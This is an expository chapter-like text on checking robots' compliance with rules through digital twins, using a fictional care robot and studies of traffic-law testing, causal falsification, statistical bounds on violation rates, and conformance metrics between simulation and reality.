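When engineers have no data to compare the twin with, they can at least check that it doesn't behave impossibly. Naeem and Seceleanu (2025), in *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, do this for a neural network that predicts the behaviour of a wood-fired boiler. A contract is a pair (A, G), meaning that whenever the assumption A holds, the guarantee G must hold too. One contract requires the water mass not to increase while the boiler is above boiling point. Their software runs the twin on selected inputs, smooths the inputs and outputs with a moving average,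 and passes both to UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems, which looks for breaches of the contract. The method needs no knowledge of the network's internals, and it revealed prediction errors. However, it checks only the simulated inputs, so finding no breach doesn't prove that the network always satisfies the contract.

Khedr and colleagues can prove some properties of their plant-pot model without running it, such as that the predicted moisture always stays between 0 and 100. Their tool generated 49 proof obligations for the main part of the model but left nearly half unchecked, because they involve values that arrive from outside while the model runs. Those values come through the data link that makes the simulation a twin. Checking the property that limits the error in moisture still requires measurements from a real pot.

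A contract for ALMI's simulated user could state that she never agrees while unconscious. The contract would catch a programming error, but it couldn't detect that she agrees too readily when awake.

### What past data can't certify

Even unlimited data about the past may not show what would happen if the robot acted differently. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, prove this with a standard result from the theory of causal inference. The argument runs as follows:

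1. A twin is correct if it predicts the effects of actions. For every starting state x₀ and every sequence of actions *a*, the distribution of its outcomes must equal the distribution of real outcomes that would follow if somebody took those actions.
2. A record contains only the outcome of the actions that somebody did take.
3. Suppose people sometimes acted differently from *a*. In those cases, nobody observed what *a* would have led to.
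4. One can therefore describe two possible worlds that agree on everything in the records but differ in the unobserved outcomes of *a*.
5. A twin that is correct in one of these worlds is wrong in the other. Since the records fit both, no amount of such data can certify the twin.

This problem arises in practice because people usually have reasons for what they do. Cornish and colleagues give the example of a fleet of cars with brake pads of different ages. Hard braking stops a car with new pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers know which pads they have, and those with old pads avoid braking hard. The records don't include the age of the pads, so hard braking always seems to work. A twin that represents only cars with new pads matches the data perfectly, while a twin that correctly represents the whole fleet appears to be wrong.

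#### Refuting a twin

The same data can still refute a twin, because the unobserved outcomes can only vary within limits. Suppose a care home has records of 100 falls. In 80 of them, a carer immediately asked whether to call for help, and 60 residents agreed. In the other 20, the carer waited, perhaps because the resident seemed too upset to answer. If carers had always asked immediately, the number who agreed would have been

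60 + 0 ≤ number who agree ≤ 60 + 20.

Of the 80 residents who answered, 60 agreed, so the share among all 100 is between 60 and 80 percent, depending on what the 20 who refused would have said. Leaving aside sampling error, a twin in which 65 percent agree may therefore be right, while one in which 90 percent agree is wrong. A simple comparison with the records would favour a twin with 75 percent, but that figure is too high if upset residents are more likely to refuse.

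The width of the range equals the share of cases in which people acted differently, here 20 percent. If carers had asked immediately after only ten falls, the range would span 90 percentage points and could refute almost nothing. This is a problem for testing a new kind of agent, which may do things that nobody in the records did.

It also limits what Bluebird's tests can show. The tests give simulated aircraft the instructions that human controllers gave at the time, but an AI agent may give different ones. The controllers may also have relied on information missing from the data, such as a pilot's tone of voice. The model's physics makes its predictions for new instructions more credible, but the traffic records alone can't confirm those predictions.

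#### Assumptions that would escape the limit

According to Cornish and colleagues, certification is possible in principle if the actions were chosen at random, as in a clinical trial, if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, or if the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next. Even then, the data must include enough cases in which the action was taken in similar circumstances.

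Determinism is a reasonable approximation for ALMI's wheels and arm, so recordings can do much to validate how it moves. The user can't reasonably be assumed to be deterministic, so randomisation is the best option for her where it is harmless, which rules out deciding at random whether to call an ambulance. With her permission, though, ALMI could decide at random whether to announce lunch immediately or five minutes later, and the makers could see how she responds.

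#### The medical test

Cornish and colleagues tried their method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared the simulator with hospital records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatments were fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, which they sorted into 25 dose combinations. They followed each patient hourly for four hours.

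They used the records of 583 patients to choose the hypotheses and those of the other 11,094 to test them. Each hypothesis was that a simulated average was not below the lowest value compatible with the records, or not above the highest. The average was of one quantity, such as blood sodium, in a particular group of patients after a particular sequence of treatments. They tested 1,442 hypotheses using 26,115 patients simulated by Pulse. A statistical correction kept the chance of any false rejection below 5 percent.

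The tests rejected hypotheses about ten quantities, including 24 of the 94 about chloride and 21 of the 94 about sodium. Pulse consistently put chloride and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high, which a developer can act on. The tests selected patients by how their condition had developed after treatment began. This was important because patients in a similar condition tend to receive the same treatment, which narrows the range. Older bounds ignored that development and led to far fewer rejections.

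The study also shows that directly comparing simulated averages with raw records can be misleading. In two cases involving bicarbonate, the averages were closer to the records in the case that the test refuted than in the one it didn't.

A twin that passes the tests can still be wrong, since the ranges may be too wide to expose its errors. The method also assumes that the real process doesn't change between when the data is recorded and when the twin is used. That assumption may soon fail for an elderly user whose health is declining.

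### The people in the twin

For most social norms, the simulated person is the weakest part of the twin. The simplest kind is a scripted avatar, which does what its programmer specified, such as the operator in the welding cell or Bluebird's simulated pilots. The pilots carry out instructions after a realistic delay, and testers can make them misunderstand one. Scripts are easy to inspect and repeat, and they are good at exposing faults, such as a guardrail that blocks a call for an unconscious user. But they provide no evidence of how often a real person would behave as scripted.

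A model fitted to recordings can estimate how often events occur, but only in the kinds of situation recorded. A language model can improvise answers to anything, but its realism needs testing too. The rehabilitation scenario that De Sanctis and colleagues propose shows how much a model of a patient may have to include. Its exercise rule depends on the patient's repetitions, earlier encouragement and physical problems. These affect one another in a real patient, because encouragement may persuade someone to continue until it hurts. A twin that leaves out this effect would make a pushy robot look harmless. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission software instead of the rules, so a twin would also need to include that software to show what happens when a patient collapses.

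#### Validating consent and distress

The twin's makers can test the simulator's "wants help" variable only indirectly, by comparing behaviour and what people later report about it, because nobody can measure in a real person what the variable represents. ALMI could ask the real user for permission to do harmless things, such as moving a chair, and a researcher could ask her an hour later whether she had really agreed. If she explains that she gave 8 of 100 recorded yeses only to make the robot stop asking, then about 8 percent of the simulated user's yeses should also be reluctant, with similar wording and delays. If the simulated user never agrees reluctantly, the twin can't reveal a robot that obtains assent by asking until people give in.

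Simulated distress needs a further test. People who know the user could rate real and simulated exchanges without knowing which is which, and the two sets of ratings should have similar distributions. But an avatar can look convincingly upset and still become upset for the wrong reasons, and a norm is concerned with how the robot's behaviour changes the user's distress. To check that the twin reproduces this effect, the makers could have ALMI repeat a harmless question either once or three times, chosen at random, and measure how much the user's rated distress rises. The simulated user's distress should rise by about as much.

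These tests would justify some confidence in how the simulated user responds to questions about chairs, but much less in how it simulates a woman lying on the floor after a fall. Volunteers can act out falls, but they know they are safe, and carers' memories of real falls are useful but selective. Until better evidence exists, any single refusal rate for real falls is partly a guess.

The makers can often avoid relying on such a guess. They could run the same falls with refusal rates from 0 to 100 percent and answering times from one second to ten minutes, and report where ALMI starts to break R3'. If it calls in time whenever the user answers within 150 seconds, the makers only need to know how often she would take longer. They might even remove the need for a guess by changing the robot to treat a minute of silence as no response and call for help.

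This approach doesn't work for a rule that ALMI must not distress the user, because her reaction then determines the verdict, and a range from calm to panic includes both compliance and violation.

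## Choosing situations and counting violations

Once ALMI's makers have a twin, they have to decide which evenings to simulate. To find a violation, they should pick situations in which ALMI is likely to fail. But to estimate how often violations occur, they have to sample situations with the same probabilities as in the user's life, even though most of her evenings are uneventful. These probabilities make up the scenario distribution.

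Runs that are good for finding faults are poor for estimating risk, and vice versa. A random sample of falls can easily miss a rare fault, while a program that searches for faults might find it within an hour and then produce 60 late calls in its next 100 runs. That 60 percent rate can't be used to estimate the user's risk, because the program chose runs that were likely to go wrong.

### How close a run came to breaking the rule

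A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" gives a search program little guidance. If ALMI calls in time in each of the first 50 runs, the program can't tell from the verdicts which run came closest to failing. The robustness margin measures this. For the four-minute duty in R3', it is the number of seconds left when ALMI calls:

margin = 240 − (time of call − time of fall).

A negative margin means the call was late. If the user falls several times in one run, the run's margin is the smallest margin among those falls, because one late call breaks the rule. For the one-minute prohibition after a refusal, the margin is the delay minus 60, so a call 20 seconds after the fall has a margin of −40.

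If ALMI calls 150 seconds after the fall, as in the twin's timings for R3' above, the margin is 90. An optimiser is a program that changes the situation slightly, runs the simulator again, and keeps the change if the margin falls. Starting from that run, it might proceed like this, with times in seconds:

| Change | Find her | Drop the errand | Get an answer | Place the call | Margin | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
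| None (she falls in the living room while ALMI is carrying a plate) | 90 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 90 | Starting point |
| She falls in the bathroom | 130 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50 | Yes |
| ALMI is carrying a full pan | 130 | 55 | 15 | 15 | 25 | Yes |
| She falls in the hall instead | 60 | 55 | 15 | 15 | 95 | No |
| The television is loud | 130 | 55 | 45 | 15 | −5 | Yes, and the rule is broken |

ALMI complied in the original run and the next three, so the verdicts from those four runs alone would not have led the optimiser towards the bathroom or the pan.

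Rules about speeds and distances have margins too. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, use the standard definition for temporal logic. The margin of a comparison such as "speed < 80" is the distance from the threshold, and the margins of longer formulas follow from it:

- margin(φ and ψ) = the smaller of the two margins
- margin(φ or ψ) = the larger of the two margins
- margin(always φ) = the smallest margin of φ at any time in the run
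- margin(eventually φ) = the largest margin of φ at any time in the run

A car that must always stay below 80 km/h and reaches 85 therefore has a margin of −5. Their version of this example gives +5, because their program measures closeness to a violation and searches for higher values.

Margins don't always help. If the user never falls, R3' has no margin for the optimiser to lower, so the optimiser has to try situations without guidance until she does. *humanAssents* is either true or false, so no change to the situation can bring it slightly closer to the other value. The simple optimiser above can also get stuck. For example, if the worst place to fall is the hall with its door closed, the optimiser may miss it by rejecting the hall before trying the door. Finally, a search that covers several rules has to keep their margins separate, because you can't meaningfully compare a margin in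 seconds with one in km/h.

### Searching for traffic violations

The best evidence so far on such searches comes from traffic law. Sun and colleagues built LawBreaker, which tests Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, in the LGSVL driving simulator. They found 60 rules in China's road traffic regulations that constrain how a vehicle behaves, and they could formalise 57 of them. One of the three they couldn't formalise requires drivers to obey ferry staff. They could test only 24 of the 57, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings.

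Drivers can break the same law in different ways. At a yellow light, a car that has reached the stop line should drive on, and one that still has room to stop should stop. A car can therefore break the law by hesitating or by rushing. LawBreaker works out such alternatives from the formula. If a rule has the form

always((a or b) → c),

the car can break it by letting *a* occur without *c*, or *b* without *c*. The 24 laws gave 82 ways to break them.

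The search uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts with 20 random situations that differ in the weather, the time of day, and the positions and speeds of other road users. For each kind of violation it hasn't yet found, it keeps the situation that came closest. It then combines and slightly alters these situations to make the next generation. Once it finds one kind of violation, it searches only for the others. After 20 more generations, it has run 420 tests.

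Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the tests ended in an accident. The newer of two versions broke all 14, while the older one broke 12. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the deep learning model that makes the newer version's decisions and drives more aggressively. Testers who looked only for collisions would have caught the cases where Apollo rushed a yellow light and crashed, but they would have missed many other violations, such as staying stopped when the light turned green.

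The genetic search did only slightly better than random testing. Averaged over three traffic situations and both versions of Apollo, it found about 23 of the 82 kinds of violation per run, while the same number of random tests found 20. The difference may be small because many of the 82 were either easy to trigger or impossible in those situations. A team with a fast simulator and little time to write a search program could reasonably start with random situations.

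The results also depend on choices the team made. The law doesn't specify how soon a car at the stop line must move on, so they chose two time steps, and a stricter limit would have produced more violations. They gave Apollo the simulator's ground truth about other road users instead of having it detect them itself, so the tests couldn't show whether it would miss a pedestrian. They repeated every violation at least three times but acknowledge that the simulator may still have caused some of them, for example through delays in its communication with Apollo.

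#### Newer searches

ROMAN, a successor to LawBreaker, uses a neural network to generate whole situations. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ROMAN*, trained it on 12,800 situations that LawBreaker had generated, and tested a later version of Apollo against 81 formalised clauses of Chinese traffic law. They compared ROMAN with LawBreaker and with an intermediate tool called ABLE. At intersections of two-way roads, the average number of violations per situation was:

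| Search tool | Average violations per situation |
|---|---|
| LawBreaker | 4.11 |
| ABLE | 5.94 |
| ROMAN | 6.41 |

Apollo, the simulator and the laws were the same in all three cases, so the differences in the counts come from the tools. This is probably the clearest reason not to read such a count as a rate. If 6.41 described Apollo's driving, LawBreaker should have found about the same number.

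A search that finds no violations is weak evidence of compliance. ABLE found no overtaking violations in ten hours, but ROMAN found some. ROMAN was also the only tool to find a violation of every clause.

ROMAN concentrates on the violations that a language model considers most important. The model scores each one from 0 to 4 for severity and for how often it occurs, and the weight is

severity × occurrence ÷ 4.

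A police officer, two developers and two test engineers reviewed the weights. However, the formula can give a fatal but rare violation less weight than a moderate and fairly common one. For example, the first gets a weight of 1 with scores of 4 and 1, while the second gets 1.5 with scores of 2 and 3. Severity alone might be a better guide for a search, because finding rare disasters is one of the main reasons to search.

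Field tests can be selective in the same way. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, monitored 20 self-driving systems at a Chinese competition, where real vehicles on real roads had to react to simulated traffic. The organisers had designed the 15 test situations to induce violations, and 17 of the 20 systems (85 percent) illegally crossed or straddled lane markings at least once. Nobody can calculate from this figure how often the systems would do so on an ordinary drive.

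### Runs that never test the rule

Vacuous passes occur when a rule's trigger is impossible, as with the spoken stop command in the welding cell. They also occur when the trigger is possible but rare.

In *STADA*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) measured the problem using rules from Virginia's driving law. Each rule has a precondition, such as approaching and then overtaking a bicycle, and a requirement that applies only when the precondition holds, such as keeping a safe distance. They identified 15 physically possible ways of meeting the preconditions and counted how many occurred in 80 simulated runs with each of two driving agents.

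| How the tester chose the situations | Share of the 15 that occurred |
|---|---|
| Traffic placed at random | 13% with one agent, 20% with the other |
| Ten times as many vehicles | 33% |
| STADA | 80% |

STADA derives its test cases from the rule. If a precondition is "a car is behind or to the left", it creates three cases: a car behind, a car to the left, and cars in both places. For each case it builds a starting scene, plans routes that should lead to the precondition, and adjusts the speeds of other vehicles to keep them near the car it is testing. It needed 10 to 12 runs to exceed the 33 percent reached on the crowded roads in 80 runs.

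One precondition that STADA missed required two cars to reach an intersection in the same twentieth of a second, which never happened. When the team replaced "at the next step" with "eventually", STADA met the precondition with both agents. A badly chosen time limit can therefore make a rule almost untestable. Another missed precondition required the agent to overtake in the opposite lane. STADA planned such routes, but the agents had not learned to do this and stayed behind the other vehicle.

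An agent can thus avoid being tested on a rule by avoiding the situations where it applies. That may be sensible for a car that would otherwise drive into oncoming traffic. But a care robot could pass every rule about the bedroom by never going in, and the user would get no help there. Saha and colleagues report which preconditions occurred but not how often the agents then broke the rules, so their results can be used to judge the tests but not the driving.

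For ALMI, the report should state how often each branch of a rule applied. If 100 simulated evenings contain eight falls and the user refuses help after one, the makers have seven tests of the duty to call and one of the prohibition.

### Coverage of situations and regulations

Situation coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests include. For R3', the list of situations might combine five rooms, four tasks that ALMI could be doing, and three responses from the user (she agrees, refuses or stays silent). That makes 60 situations, so tests that include 45 of them cover 75 percent.

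Sixty runs are manageable, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each new feature. Instead of testing every combination, testers often cover every pair of values, which here takes only 20 runs. This can miss faults that depend on more than two features. In the search above, ALMI called too late only when the user fell in the bathroom, the pan was full and the television was loud. If nobody had listed the television as a feature, even 100 percent coverage would have included the fault only by luck.

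Regulations are a good source for the list, because they name situations that lawmakers considered important. Jian and colleagues divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and linked each provision to a tree of 227 traffic features, such as T-intersections and work zones. A provision applies if the situation has all the features linked to it:

features of the provision ⊆ features of the situation.

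They used this test to find the laws that apply in a given situation. A tester could also use it to find provisions that apply in none of the planned situations. It can also save work, because situations with the same combination of features should be subject to the same provisions, and the 5,897 recorded scenarios in their main dataset contained only 896 different combinations.

Their software, based on a language model, found 95 percent of the features that human annotators had linked to a provision, but about a quarter of the features it proposed were wrong. A superfluous feature can wrongly narrow a provision's scope. For example, if the software links a provision about traffic lights to intersections, the provision will seem not to apply at a light between intersections. People should probably check these links before anyone relies on the coverage figure.

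#### Scenarios for business agents

Developers of AI agents for banks and hospitals can also derive test scenarios from regulations. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) asked a language model to write 1,800 scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. They gave the model four kinds of information, the most elaborate of which was an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and regulations. They measured how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios tested and how many of 25 planted faults they exposed when run on faulty agents.

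| What the model received | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry (plain prompting) | about 41% | 48% |
| Invented user personas and categories of scenario | 33.1% | 53% |
| Passages of text retrieved from the ontology | about 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48.3% | 40% |

The ontology clearly did better than the personas on coverage, but its advantage over plain prompting and retrieved text may be chance. Tuan and Sanyal corrected the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce differences this large, because making three comparisons raises the risk of a false alarm. The corrected values were 0.0006 for personas, 0.243 for plain prompting and 1.0 for retrieved text. The last two are far above the usual limit of 0.05. The result for personas held up when Tuan and Sanyal used two other language models to write the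 scenarios.

Better coverage didn't lead to better fault detection. The ontology had the lowest detection rate in the table, though the differences between methods were not statistically significant. A scenario can include a reporting threshold of $10,000 without using an amount that would reveal that an agent is applying the wrong threshold.

The study is also not fully independent. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and he founded the company that sells the platform. The same language model wrote and judged the original scenarios. Still, the paper reports its unfavourable results openly. Even its best method left more than half of the requirements untested, while Tuan and Sanyal propose 95 percent coverage as a condition for certifying an agent.

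#### Planting faults

In mutation analysis, testers evaluate a set of tests by making faulty copies of the software, called mutants, and counting how many the tests detect. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to robots that use deep learning. Its mutants randomly switch off parts of a neural network while it is working, so an object detector may miss objects or report ones that aren't there. Since the mutants behave randomly, Lu and colleagues run each test several times and count a mutant as detected only if its output differs significantly from the original's. In three industrial robotics cases with eight sets of tests, their new scores distinguished good sets from poor ones better than the traditional score did.

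ALMI's makers could weaken its person detector until it misses half of the people on the floor. If every run still passes R3', the situations are too easy or the monitor is reading the wrong data. In this method, Lu and colleagues count any significant change in the detector's output, but a test of R3' should count only changes in the verdict.

### What a clean set of runs proves

To estimate a rate, the makers draw situations at random from the scenario distribution and count the violations. Suppose they find none in *n* runs. If ALMI breaks the rule with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is

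(1 − p)ⁿ.

This chance shrinks as *p* grows. The makers want the largest *p* that the clean result leaves plausible, and the usual convention is to stop where the chance reaches 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 clean runs, the bound is 2.95 percent. The same bound applies to the 100 clean runs of the welding cell that Douthwaite and colleagues built, if one treats them as independent. The 95 percent confidence level means that if ALMI's true violation rate were above 2.95 percent, fewer than 5 in 100 such series of tests would come out clean. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below the bound.

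The bound changes considerably with what the makers count:

| Clean result | Calculation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs in which the rule applied | 1 − 0.05^(1/100) | 2.95% |
| 100 runs, but a fall in only 8 | 1 − 0.05^(1/8) | 31.2% of falls |
| 100 runs for each of 20 rules, judged together | 1 − 0.0025^(1/100) | about 5.8% for each rule |
| About 30,000 runs | 1 − 0.05^(1/30,000) | 1 in 10,000 |

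In the second row, the makers can still claim that violations of R3' occur on at most 2.95 percent of evenings. But most evenings have no fall. The user needs to know whether ALMI will call in time when she falls, and eight falls are too few to rule out that it fails almost a third of the time.

The third row accounts for the number of rules. Each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so among 20 bounds at least one may well be wrong. To keep the chance of any error below 5 percent, the makers divide 0.05 by 20 and use 0.0025 in the formula.

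For large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which explains the last row. Halving the bound takes twice as many clean runs, so if a violation must be extremely rare, confirming this by simulation takes a very large number of runs.

A single violation in 100 runs would raise the bound from 2.95 to about 4.7 percent. If five recordings stop before the deadline, leaving those runs undecided, the makers can't discard them, because slow runs are the most likely to remain unfinished. The cautious choice is to count all five as violations, which gives a bound of about 10 percent, though longer recordings would be better.

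Situations can easily fail to be independent. Ten falls, each replayed ten times with slightly different sensor noise, provide much less information than 100 separate falls. The makers also need 100 new situations after they repair the software. Suppose they find three violations, correct the software, and run the same 100 situations again without a violation. They now know that the corrections work in those situations, but the bound no longer holds because they fitted the software to the test.

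### Estimating rare violations

The makers can save many runs by simulating only evenings on which the user falls. Suppose they draw 300 falls at random from those she might have, and ALMI calls in time after every one. The upper bound on late calls is then about 1 percent of falls. If she falls on one evening in 200, late calls occur on at most about 1 evening in 20,000. To reach the same bound by simulating ordinary evenings, the makers would need about 60,000 runs without a late call. The saving depends on knowing how often she falls, which the makers can't learn from the simulator.

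Importance sampling applies this idea more generally. The makers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur, and then give each violation a smaller weight to compensate. If a situation *x* has probability P(x) in the scenario distribution and Q(x) in the simulated sample, a violation in that situation counts as

P(x) / Q(x)

violations. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

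Suppose the user takes more than two minutes to answer after 1 fall in 1,000. The makers simulate 1,000 falls and make her answer slowly in half of them. A violation with a slow answer then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If ALMI calls late in 400 of the 500 slow cases and in none of the others, the estimate is

400 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0008,

or 8 late calls in 10,000 falls. With ordinary sampling, the makers would expect less than one late call in 1,000 runs, so they would learn very little about the rate.

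However, this makes the estimate sensitive to mistakes. If slow answers really follow 1 fall in 100, the correct result is ten times as high, and nothing in the simulated runs would reveal the error. A single unexpected violation can also change the estimate greatly. The quick answers have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2, so one late call among them would raise the estimate from 8 to about 28 in 10,000. That one run would count for more than the other 400 late calls combined. If the makers leave a kind of situation out of the sample, the estimate omits every violation that would occur in it.

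A search can help to choose the sample because it shows where violations cluster, but its runs usually can't serve as the sample. Weighting them requires knowing how likely the search was to generate each situation, which is hard to calculate when a genetic algorithm breeds each generation from the results of the last. It is simpler to stop the search, define a new distribution that favours the dangerous situations, and draw new runs from it.

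### Where the scenario distribution comes from

Every rate and bound above applies to a particular distribution of scenarios. If the real user's evenings differ from the simulated ones, the result may be wrong for her even if the arithmetic is correct. More runs don't fix this, because they only make the estimate more precise for the simulated evenings.

Records of real operation are the best source of test situations, if nobody selected them for another purpose. Project Bluebird's flight records come close, though they leave out emergencies. Some of Jian and colleagues' scenarios come from video clips of high-risk driving. These scenarios are valuable for testing, but dangerous moments are much more common in them than on the road, so a violation rate calculated from them would probably be too high.

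ALMI's makers have a harder task, because their recordings will probably include no falls. They would have to use data about other people of similar age and health, and ask the user's carers what seems likely. If they instead set the simulator to select every room equally often, they would still be choosing a distribution, but without evidence for it.

The robot can also change the distribution. If ALMI's reminders make the user hurry to the kitchen, she may fall there more often than she did before it arrived. Earlier records can't show this, so the makers would have to update the distribution once ALMI is at work.

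Results are more useful if they include a rate for each kind of situation as well as an average. Suppose ALMI calls late after 6 percent of falls in the bathroom and 0.5 percent of falls elsewhere. If a tenth of the user's falls happen in the bathroom, the overall rate is about 1 percent, and if half of them do, it is over 3 percent. A carer who knows that the user has slipped in the shower twice this year can then see that the average is too low for her.

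## Carrying a result from the twin to the real system

In one simulated evening, the user falls in the hall and ALMI calls emergency support 3 minutes 10 seconds later. R3' allows four minutes, so ALMI complied with 50 seconds to spare. The real robot will be somewhat faster or slower, because its wheels slip on the rug or the user hesitates before answering. The verdict also holds in her flat if such differences delay the call by no more than 50 seconds. Engineers who compare models of cars and aircraft have proved several theorems of this kind, and these theorems could supply the second half of the formal link that Calinescu and colleagues found missing.

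### Margins and gaps

Let ρ(x) be the robustness margin of the twin's trace x, and let d(x, y) be the distance between x and the real trace y. The basic theorem is:

if ρ(x) ≥ e and d(x, y) < e, then y satisfies the rule.

It requires a distance that limits how much the margin can change:

|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

The real system's margin is then at least ρ(x) − d(x, y), which is more than zero. According to *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023), the usual margins of temporal logic meet this condition if d is the largest difference between the two signals at any one moment.

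Suppose ALMI must stay at least 50 centimetres from the user while it drives. In the twin it never comes closer than 70 centimetres, so its margin is 20. If the real and simulated distances never differ by more than 15 centimetres at the same moment, the real robot stays at least 55 centimetres away.

The same reasoning applies to violations. If ALMI calls a minute late in the twin, and the real delay differs by at most 30 seconds, the real call would be at least 30 seconds late. The makers can then correct the software without staging the fall. Compliance in the real system remains uncertain only for runs with margins between −30 and 30 seconds.

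### Differences in timing

Comparing two signals moment by moment works badly when one lags behind the other. If the real robot follows the simulated route at half a metre per second but starts two seconds late, the two positions differ by a metre for most of the trip, even though the behaviour is practically the same.

Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos (2014), in *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, asked how to measure the closeness of a model and a system derived from it. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* also gives rules for rewriting a formula that the first satisfies into one that the second satisfies. A related paper, *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), uses one tolerance for time, τ, and another for value, ε. Two traces are close if for every moment t in one there is a moment t′ in the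 other such that

|t − t′| < τ and |x(t) − y(t′)| < ε.

With τ set to three seconds, the late robot counts as close to the simulated one even if ε is tiny. The paper expresses closeness as a temporal-logic formula about both systems running side by side. A program can then search for runs that violate that formula, as in the searches for traffic violations.

However, this definition allows events to occur in a different order in the two traces. Suppose that in the twin, ALMI asks the user at 55 seconds whether to call and then calls at 58 seconds, while the real robot calls at 55 seconds and asks at 58. Each event is three seconds from its counterpart, so the traces are close for τ = 5. But only the simulated robot obeys a rule that it must ask before calling.

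The Skorokhod metric preserves the order. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, describe a timeline that one can stretch and compress but not break. A retiming r is one way of doing this. Its cost is the larger of two numbers, the greatest shift in time and the greatest difference in value that remains after the shift:

cost(r) = max( max |r(t) − t|, max |x(r(t)) − y(t)| ).

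The distance between two traces is the smallest mismatch that any retiming can achieve. This number covers both time and value, so the tester first has to choose a scale, such as counting one second the same as ten centimetres. No retiming can swap the order of the question and the call, so the distance between the two robots' traces in the last example is infinite.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if one trace satisfies a timed rule, every trace less than δ away satisfies a relaxed version of it. A response due between *a* and *b* seconds after the trigger becomes due between

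a − 2δ and b + 2δ.

The time between two events can change by up to twice the maximum shift in each event, as with timing errors in the trace mapping. ALMI's makers would work backwards from the rule for the flat and test the twin against a stricter one. If each event can shift by up to 15 seconds, a call within three and a half minutes in the twin guarantees one within four minutes in the flat.

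For the call at 3 minutes 10 seconds, it therefore matters which timing error the makers have measured:

| Largest timing error | Latest possible real call | Does the verdict carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds in the delay from fall to call | 3:40 | Yes |
| 60 seconds in the delay from fall to call | 4:10 | Not necessarily |
| 20 seconds in the time of each event | 3:50 | Yes |
| 30 seconds in the time of each event | 4:10 | Not necessarily |

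If the makers start both clocks at the fall, only the time of the call can shift, and a 30-second error is harmless again. The one-minute prohibition needs a separate check. If the simulated user refuses help and ALMI calls after 70 seconds, it complies by only ten seconds, so a 30-second error could put the real call inside the prohibited minute.

Deshmukh and colleagues built a tool that searches for inputs that make two models' outputs diverge. In one case study, the models differed only in the numerical method used to solve their equations, yet their outputs diverged enough to violate a requirement on how quickly the system settles. A twin's software settings can therefore change a verdict even if its physics is right. The search finds only a lower bound on the largest possible gap between the models' outputs.

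### Events and answers that have no distance

Now suppose the simulated camera recognises the fallen user after five seconds, but the real camera never does because her dressing gown matches the carpet. The robot's perceived trace contains *HumanOnFloor* in the twin but not in the flat, and changing the timing of events cannot add the missing one. Deshmukh and colleagues set the distance between different sets of events to infinity, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

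A small physical difference can cause this. Suppose the detector reports a person when its confidence exceeds 0.5, and the confidence is 0.52 in the twin and 0.49 in the flat. If the makers treated the confidence as a signal, they could see that the 0.03 gap between the twin and the flat is larger than the twin's 0.02 margin above the threshold. But they would need matching images from both places to measure that gap, and a neural network's confidence can change abruptly with the light or the user's posture.

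Assent is even harder because *humanAssents* is either true or false, so the twin's value either equals the real one or is infinitely far from it. The speech recogniser may output a probability that the user said "yes", but that probability reflects how clearly she spoke and doesn't measure whether she meant it.

One can avoid measuring distances by comparing how often two systems satisfy a rule. Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test for this in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* and applied it to full and simplified models of a Toyota powertrain and of power grids, and to two kinds of lane-keeping controller. If the satisfaction rates of the twin and the real system differ by at most *c*, the real system's violation rate is at most the twin's plus *c*.

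Qin and colleagues object that two systems can satisfy a rule about equally often and still behave completely differently. That may not matter if the makers care about only one rule, but the result doesn't carry over to other rules. The greater difficulty for ALMI is that its makers need real falls to estimate the real system's rate, and once they have that estimate they no longer need the twin's. The method is more useful for showing that a fast simulator can replace a slow one.

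### Gaps that vary from run to run

The makers can't promise that the real delay will always be within 30 seconds of the simulated one, but they can estimate how often it will be. Qin and colleagues call two systems (ε, δ)-conformant if, when both receive the same input,

P(gap ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose also that the twin's margin is at least *c* with probability 1 − δ′. The real margin can fall below c − ε only if the twin's margin was below *c* or the gap was above ε. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

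P(real margin ≥ c − ε) ≥ 1 − δ − δ′.

This version can handle a missed fall. If only the simulated robot detects the user, that pair of runs counts as one with too large a gap.

Qin and colleagues estimate the tolerance ε with conformal prediction, a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The tester runs *k* pairs, sorts the gaps from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 60 pairs and δ = 5 percent, this is the 58th, or third largest. On a simulated car, 50 pairs gave a tolerance of 0.78 and 3,000 pairs gave 0.71. In tests on 1,000 further pairs, the 0.78 tolerance held 98.7 percent of the time and the 0.71 tolerance held 95.2 percent of the time. A small sample can produce a usable tolerance, though a wider one than necessary.

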